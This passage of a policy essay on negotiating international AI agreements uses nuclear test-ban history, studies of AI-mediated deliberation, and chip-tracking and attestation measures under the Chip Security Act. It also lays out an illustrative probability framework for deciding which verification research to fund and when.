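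The 1958 conference suggests how to write one that lasts. Its conclusions rested on data from one explosion. When the Americans later presented new measurements they had made alone, the Soviets refused to consider them, saying the Americans had used different seismometers from those the experts had specified. The later expert group avoided much of this trouble by having many countries collect and analyse the same data in joint trials. For AI, American and Chinese testers could similarly run the same evaluations on the same models, and agree beforehand on how to add new results.

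Experts also need to separate the facts from the question of how much risk is acceptable. President Eisenhower's first panel on monitoring a test ban included no diplomats or political scientists, but it still gave a view on whether a ban would benefit the United States, and opponents attacked it for that. During planning for the Geneva meeting, Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. He was right that the decision was political, but he also needed to know what the monitoring network could detect.

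Even a good assessment may persuade nobody at first. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or clear experimental evidence of a severe threat could turn a disputed view of the danger into a consensus. They point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated deeply and fairly quickly. Researchers can supply the experimental evidence, but they can't choose when leaders pay attention.

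### AI that looks for common ground

A newer idea is to have AI help people find wording that they can all accept. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described in 2024. It uses two language models. One writes possible group statements, and the other predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. A discussion works like this:

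1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a social or political question.
2. The system drafts several statements and picks the one that it expects the group to approve of most.
3. The members criticise that statement.
4. The system revises it in the light of their criticisms.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In part of the study, human mediators also wrote statements, and participants preferred the AI's, rating them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, while people who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together.

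The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts it at just over 56 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no preference, and reports that the system took account of minority opinions and did not simply side with the majority. The fall in division matters more here, since negotiators need people to move closer to agreement and not only to like the wording.

Later work has mostly examined the limits of the idea. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* relays Volpe's 2025 objection that a system aiming for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not treat consensus as the goal of discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. That study asked about attitudes without letting people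 try a working system, so it does not contradict the British results. People could dislike the idea of an AI mediator and still like what it writes.

A mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but the participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as a bottleneck and proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. Diplomats are already representatives, and much of their delay comes from waiting for instructions from their governments. An AI delegate would have to wait for the same instructions unless its government let it make concessions by itself, which few governments would risk over their most important technology.

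States differ from citizens in their incentives as well as their speed. People in an experiment speak for themselves, have little to gain by hiding their views and lose nothing by changing their minds, whereas a negotiator speaks for a government and may gain a great deal by hiding what it would accept. Suppose one state could accept up to six inspections a year but says three, and another could accept as few as four but says ten. Any number from four to six would suit both, but an AI mediator working from these stated limits would find no overlap. If the states expect it to split the difference, each has a reason to exaggerate further. A state could tell the mediator its real limit in confidence, but a Chinese ministry is unlikely to trust an American company's model with that information, and an American agency would be just as wary of a Chinese model.

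Agreement on words is also worth less between states. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Diplomats often use wording that both sides accept in this way, and it can hide a dispute. In April 1958 Eisenhower called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would certainly follow, while the Americans meant that the studies would show whether a treaty was possible. An AI that searches for the sentence most likely to win approval could easily produce more ambiguous wording like this, and in a treaty on AI the two sides might discover their disagreement only when inspectors arrived.

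AI could still save negotiators time on work that doesn't require them to reveal anything, such as comparing drafts in several languages, finding clauses that contradict each other, or listing every term that two delegations seem to read differently. A system like the Habermas Machine might be more useful inside a country, where legislators and the public have to accept a text that diplomats have already agreed on. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well such tools work, even among citizens. For the invented timeline, a planner should probably assume that AI shortens the negotiation by a few weeks but doesn't shorten the bargaining itself.

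### When waiting for tools becomes an excuse

A government that wants to avoid an agreement can use the prospect of better tools to stall, by promising to sign once monitoring is good enough and never defining "good enough". The history of the nuclear test ban gives this objection some support, because the monitoring that American officials wanted in 1963 existed by the end of the decade and no comprehensive ban followed. Delay is also harmful in AI, since chips spread and training becomes more efficient while governments wait.

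But some agreements become acceptable only when each party can check that the others are complying. A state that limits its own AI while a rival secretly continues may end up weaker and no safer. Baker and colleagues describe how this fear already influences policy within countries. In Washington, lobbyists have argued that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China, and the Chinese government has retreated from stricter proposals amid warnings that failing to develop AI is the greatest threat to security. Reliable monitoring would remove the best argument of those who oppose strict rules on these grounds, though it would not convince all of them.

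A government's actions show more reliably than its statements whether it is waiting in good faith for better monitoring. If it is, it can name the standard that monitoring has to meet, help pay for the research and sign whatever it can already verify. The United States came close to this in February 1960, when it proposed a ban on all nuclear tests in the air and under water and on underground tests above magnitude 4.75. It also proposed joint research to lower that limit. The Soviet Union at first rejected a phased ban, but in March it accepted most of the plan. The two sides then failed to agree on inspections and on whether to suspend smaller tests during the research.

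An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. It might at first cover only the largest declared data centres and commit both sides to work together on detecting smaller ones. But a partial agreement could remove the pressure for a full one. Public fear of radioactive fallout had driven the campaign against testing, and the 1963 treaty greatly reduced the fallout while the tests continued underground. Work on a comprehensive ban then largely stopped for a generation. A first agreement on AI should therefore set a date when its limits tighten unless the parties vote to keep them unchanged, so that a government that wants to delay has to say so openly.

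## Choosing which research to fund and when

A funder who knows what research can do for each step of a plan must still choose between projects, such as a sensor for treaty inspectors and a safer chip for a developer's data centre. The funder can compare them by how much each raises the chance that the whole plan works. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the invented four-step plan has a 0.8 chance that the leading developer aligns its model, 0.3 that it prevents theft of the model's weights, 0.5 that governments enforce limits on rivals, and 0.4 that states gain enough time to agree. If all four steps must succeed and their chances are independent, the plan's chance of working is their product, 0.048.

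| Change | Calculation | Chance of the whole plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.048 | |
| Weights rise from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| Alignment rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.006 |

Raising one link's chance by 0.1 helps most when that link is the weakest, because the plan's chance of success rises by 0.1 times the product of the other three chances. But a link that is very unlikely to succeed makes work on all the others less valuable. If the chance of agreement were 0.04, both gains in the table would be a tenth as large, and the money might do more for a plan that needs no agreement.

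### Comparing projects

These gains assume that somebody has already built the tool and put it to use. For a project that has not started, a funder can use this formula:

*value per dollar = gain × chance of success × chance of adoption × chance of arriving in time ÷ cost*

The chance of adoption is conditional on the tool working, and the chance of arriving in time is conditional on the tool working and being adopted. The table applies the formula to three invented projects.

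| | Tamper-resistant chip | Better alignment test | Trial of chip tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link it improves | Weights, 0.3 to 0.4 | Alignment, 0.8 to 0.9 | Enforcement, 0.5 to 0.55 |
| Gain once in use | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.0048 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of adoption | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of arriving in time | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected gain | 0.00096 | 0.00243 | 0.00207 |
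| Cost | $40 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Expected gain per $1 million | 24 in a million | 122 in a million | 415 in a million |

The trial ranks first. The chip would help most if it were ready, but it ranks last because it has only a 6 per cent chance of being ready. A funder with $25 million should pay for the trial and the alignment test, since running the same trial five times would add little.

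Breaking the chance of adoption into parts helps avoid a careless guess. The Chip Security Act would not guarantee that companies use pings. Suppose the bill has a 0.8 chance of becoming law, and that companies have a 0.7 chance of using pings if it does and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. The chance of adoption is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.6.

Customers' incentives also affect whether tracking software is adopted. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia said the firm would gladly install Nvidia's tracking software if this helped its customers get approval to buy chips. An export agency could therefore make adoption more likely, without any new research, by approving tracked chips faster.

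### Links with a backup

Some links can hold in more than one way. Suppose chip tracking gives the enforcement link its 0.5 chance, and investigators working from sales records would have a 0.4 chance of doing the same job without it. If the two are independent, the link fails only when both fail:

*1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7*

The plan's chance of success rises from 0.048 to 0.067, slightly more than if the weights link were improved to 0.4. The backup also makes further work on tracking less valuable. Raising tracking from 0.5 to 0.6 now adds 0.06 to the link instead of 0.10, because the investigators would have succeeded anyway in four cases out of ten.

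Evidence can come from unexpected places. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, from Tom's Hardware, describes how the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 restricted chips through a health-monitoring program that data centres sometimes leave open to the internet. Lava couldn't establish where the chips were, but its method didn't require special features in the chips or any new law.

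### Three links that depend on attestation

A backup is worth much less if it can fail for the same reason as the original. Here, the most important part that the two share is attestation.

Nvidia's location software relies on confidential computing, according to TRT World. Weight protection and some proposals for outside testing also rely on it. Someone who could forge attestations might therefore make a smuggled chip appear to be in Malaysia, get a key server to release the weights, or certify a test that never took place.

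The damage a flaw does depends on whether it affects one chip or all of them. A smuggler has to copy a separate key for every chip, but someone stealing model weights may need to compromise only one, because a single copy of the model is enough. One forged report could also be enough to pass a test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes attacking thousands of chips one by one as economically implausible, even for a state. It regards a backdoor planted during design or manufacture as the more serious danger, since that would affect a whole production run and so could weaken all three links at once.

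Outsiders have trouble judging how likely such a flaw is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, found that Nvidia discloses too little about the design for others to evaluate it easily. For Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia says it supplies the chip, the root certificate behind the chip's signature and the online service that checks the signature. CSIS notes that the first draft of the Chip Security Act did not specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised its protected area.

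A planner can account for a shared part by calculating the plan's chance of success twice, once with attestation secure and once with it broken. Suppose attestation has a 0.75 chance of staying secure.

| Link | If attestation is secure | If attestation is broken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, which outside tests help to check | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weights | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Enforcement, which uses location checks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
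| Agreement | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Whole plan | 0.086 | 0 | 0.065 |

The averages are the same as before, but the plan's chance of success is 0.065 instead of 0.048 because the failures are shared. One broken link is enough to ruin the plan, so three links breaking together do less harm than three breaking on separate occasions.

If research raises the chance that attestation stays secure from 0.75 to 0.85, the plan's chance of success rises by 0.0086. A funder who looked only at chip tracking would put the gain at 0.0038 and might turn the project down. Three funders who each calculated the gain for their own link and added the results would get 0.0126, which is too high. Somebody has to calculate the gain for the whole plan, and a funder who specialises in one link is unlikely to.

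Shared failure matters most for backups. Suppose attestation has a 75 per cent chance of being secure, and two tracking methods each have a 60 per cent chance of working if it is secure and no chance if it is broken. Each method then has a 45 per cent chance of working overall. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 70 per cent, but because both rely on attestation, it is 63 per cent. Adding more such methods can never raise it above 75 per cent. If a government instead paired one of the methods with a programme of physical inspections that also has a 45 per cent chance of working but doesn't use attestation, the chance that at least one works would be 70 per cent.

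The chip fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose could make tracking partly independent of attestation. They would not help protect the weights, because the key server would still rely on attestation.

### When to start

A simple rule follows from lead time:

*latest start = date the tool is needed − lead time*

For an essential link, the planner should use the upper end of the lead-time estimate. Projects that must start before the next funding round to finish on time should come first, even if nobody will need the tool for years. Work with a short lead time can wait until the need is clearer, unless a cheap early trial could show that the idea won't work.

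| What has to change | Evidence on how long it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software on existing chips | A few weeks for a prototype | Foundation for American Innovation |
| Software on existing chips | About five months from reports of a private demonstration in December 2025 to general release in May 2026 | TRT World, NVIDIA |
| The design of a new chip | Two to three years for major changes | CSIS |
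| The design of a new chip | 18 months to four years for governance features | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Most of the chips in use | About four more years after the new design is ready | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

Suppose a treaty needs meters inside most of the world's AI chips by the end of 2032. Designing the new chips and replacing the old ones takes five and a half to eight years, so the latest possible start is between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2027. By the eight-year estimate, it is already too late to start, so the planner should also fund something faster, such as devices that attach to existing data centres. If the treaty needed only a software update that takes two years, work could start as late as the end of 2030.

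How long a planner must wait for new hardware also depends on whose chips must change. A developer that wants tamper-resistant chips for its own model has to wait for the new design, but not for the rest of the world to replace its hardware. Tracking smuggled chips does depend on that wider replacement, because a smuggler can choose an older chip.

Older chips are staying in use. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000. Fast growth in the total stock can hide how many old chips remain. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and nobody retired any, chips made after a redesign would be 94 per cent of the total after four years, but there would be just as many old chips as on the first day. Their number matters more than the percentage if a few thousand unmonitored chips are enough to break the rule.

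Even software can depend on new hardware, as the attestation in Fleet Intelligence does. But the ping prototype ran on the older H100, so Nvidia could probably do more for older chips. If so, the delay comes from Nvidia's product decision, and a research grant would not shorten it.

### How an audit goes wrong

The most tempting mistake is to count a prototype as a working link. Two signs of this mistake are that nobody has tried to cheat the tool and that its supporters give no figure for how much of the problem it covers. Fleet Intelligence, for example, runs on more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions are in service in approved countries. Even if that means only 20 million, the software covers about 0.5% of them. Labels can add to the confusion, as in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, where the top category, "currently deployable", includes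 mechanisms that exist only as functional prototypes.

A tool may also have no owner, which shows when nobody can name the person who receives an alarm and must act on it. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to install its software, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce this or what the penalty is. Nvidia is appointing a chief compliance officer who will report directly to its chief executive, so the software may soon have an owner.

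Studies are harder to judge, because a government can commission one to learn something or to put off a decision. A study meant for delay usually has no deadline, and nobody has agreed what result would lead to action. The trade groups asked for a feasibility review and demanded that legislation wait for it. CSIS also wanted a review before any mandate, but it had a better reason. It wanted the government's standards institute to separate sound technology from start-ups' unproven claims. A legislature can have the review and still set a date. The Chip Security Act does this for stronger mechanisms, and the assessment would have to include the cost of defeating them at scale, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Act's weak point is that Commerce could read a favourable report and still require nothing.

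The opposite error is to mandate a tool before it is ready, which happens when the legal deadline is shorter than the tool's lead time. Critics said the Chip Security Act did this because its original deadline was 180 days. That criticism was partly unfair, because the original text, in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, not a redesign that no one had finished. A July 2025 revision, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed more time and changed "outfitted with" security mechanisms to "secured by" them, which seems to leave room for checks outside the chip.

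A proposal expected next year fits the description better. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a bill that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that still lack working prototypes. Such a law could still be useful if its deadline left time for the research, because chip companies would then have a reason to do it.

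The probabilities can look more exact than they are. On 3 December 2026, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who saw "as much as a 65% chance" that at least a couple of chip measures would pass. That figure is an upper limit, and it isn't specific to the tracking bill. The bills' prospects improved greatly the same day, but Eastland recalls that Nvidia led a successful campaign a year earlier to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. An auditor shouldn't enter 0.65 for the tracking mandate, because the figure is a loose guess about a different question.

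Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number. If each chance in the four-link plan could be 0.1 higher or lower, the plan's chance lies anywhere from 0.017 to 0.108, so the difference between 0.048 and 0.05 is not worth arguing about. Rankings often stay the same despite this uncertainty. Anywhere within those ranges, a 0.1 improvement to the weights link helps the plan more than a 0.1 improvement to alignment. In the table of projects, the trial of chip tracking ranks first unless its chance of adoption is below about 0.18. A ranking is falsely precise if it changes when the numbers move by less than informed people disagree about them.

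### A form for one link

An auditor can put the whole assessment of a link on one page. The example shows how an auditor might have filled in that page in the first week of December 2026 for the invented claim about exports, with the claim's date moved to 2028. The project and all the probabilities are also invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What must be true? | From January 2028, if an excluded buyer obtains more than 10,000 restricted chips, the exporting government finds out and cuts off the supply within 90 days |
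| How likely is it now? | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| What would a perfect tool leave undone? | BIS has more leads than it can handle, and senior officials may delay a decision |
| What would full political will leave unsolved? | Nobody knows how well pings work against determined smugglers, or how cheaply someone could copy a chip's key |
| Which research would help? | A six-month trial in 40 data centres, with a hired team that earns a bonus for every chip it moves unnoticed |
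| What would it do for the agency? | Replace some routine visits, and give investigators better evidence |
| Who has to adopt the result? | Nvidia and its customers, and the Commerce Department if the bill passes |
| Who acts on an alarm? | BIS, but it has not named a team for this |
| How much does the tool cover today? | More than 100,000 chips out of tens of millions |
| When must work start? | By the end of January 2027, allowing six months for the trial and five for a software update |
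| What else depends on the same part? | Protection of weights and outside testing, through attestation |
| Which backup avoids that part? | Physical inspections and sales records |
| What are the project's chances? | Success 0.8, adoption 0.6, arrival in time 0.9 |
| What does it cost, and what does the plan gain? | $5 million for an expected gain of 0.002 |
| Which warning signs are present? | Low coverage, no clear owner for alarms, and no published penalty for refusing the software |
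| What would change the decision? | Proof that copying keys is cheap, which would move the money to chip fingerprints |
| Decision | Fund the trial now, on condition that BIS names a team to receive the alarms, and review it in July 2027 |
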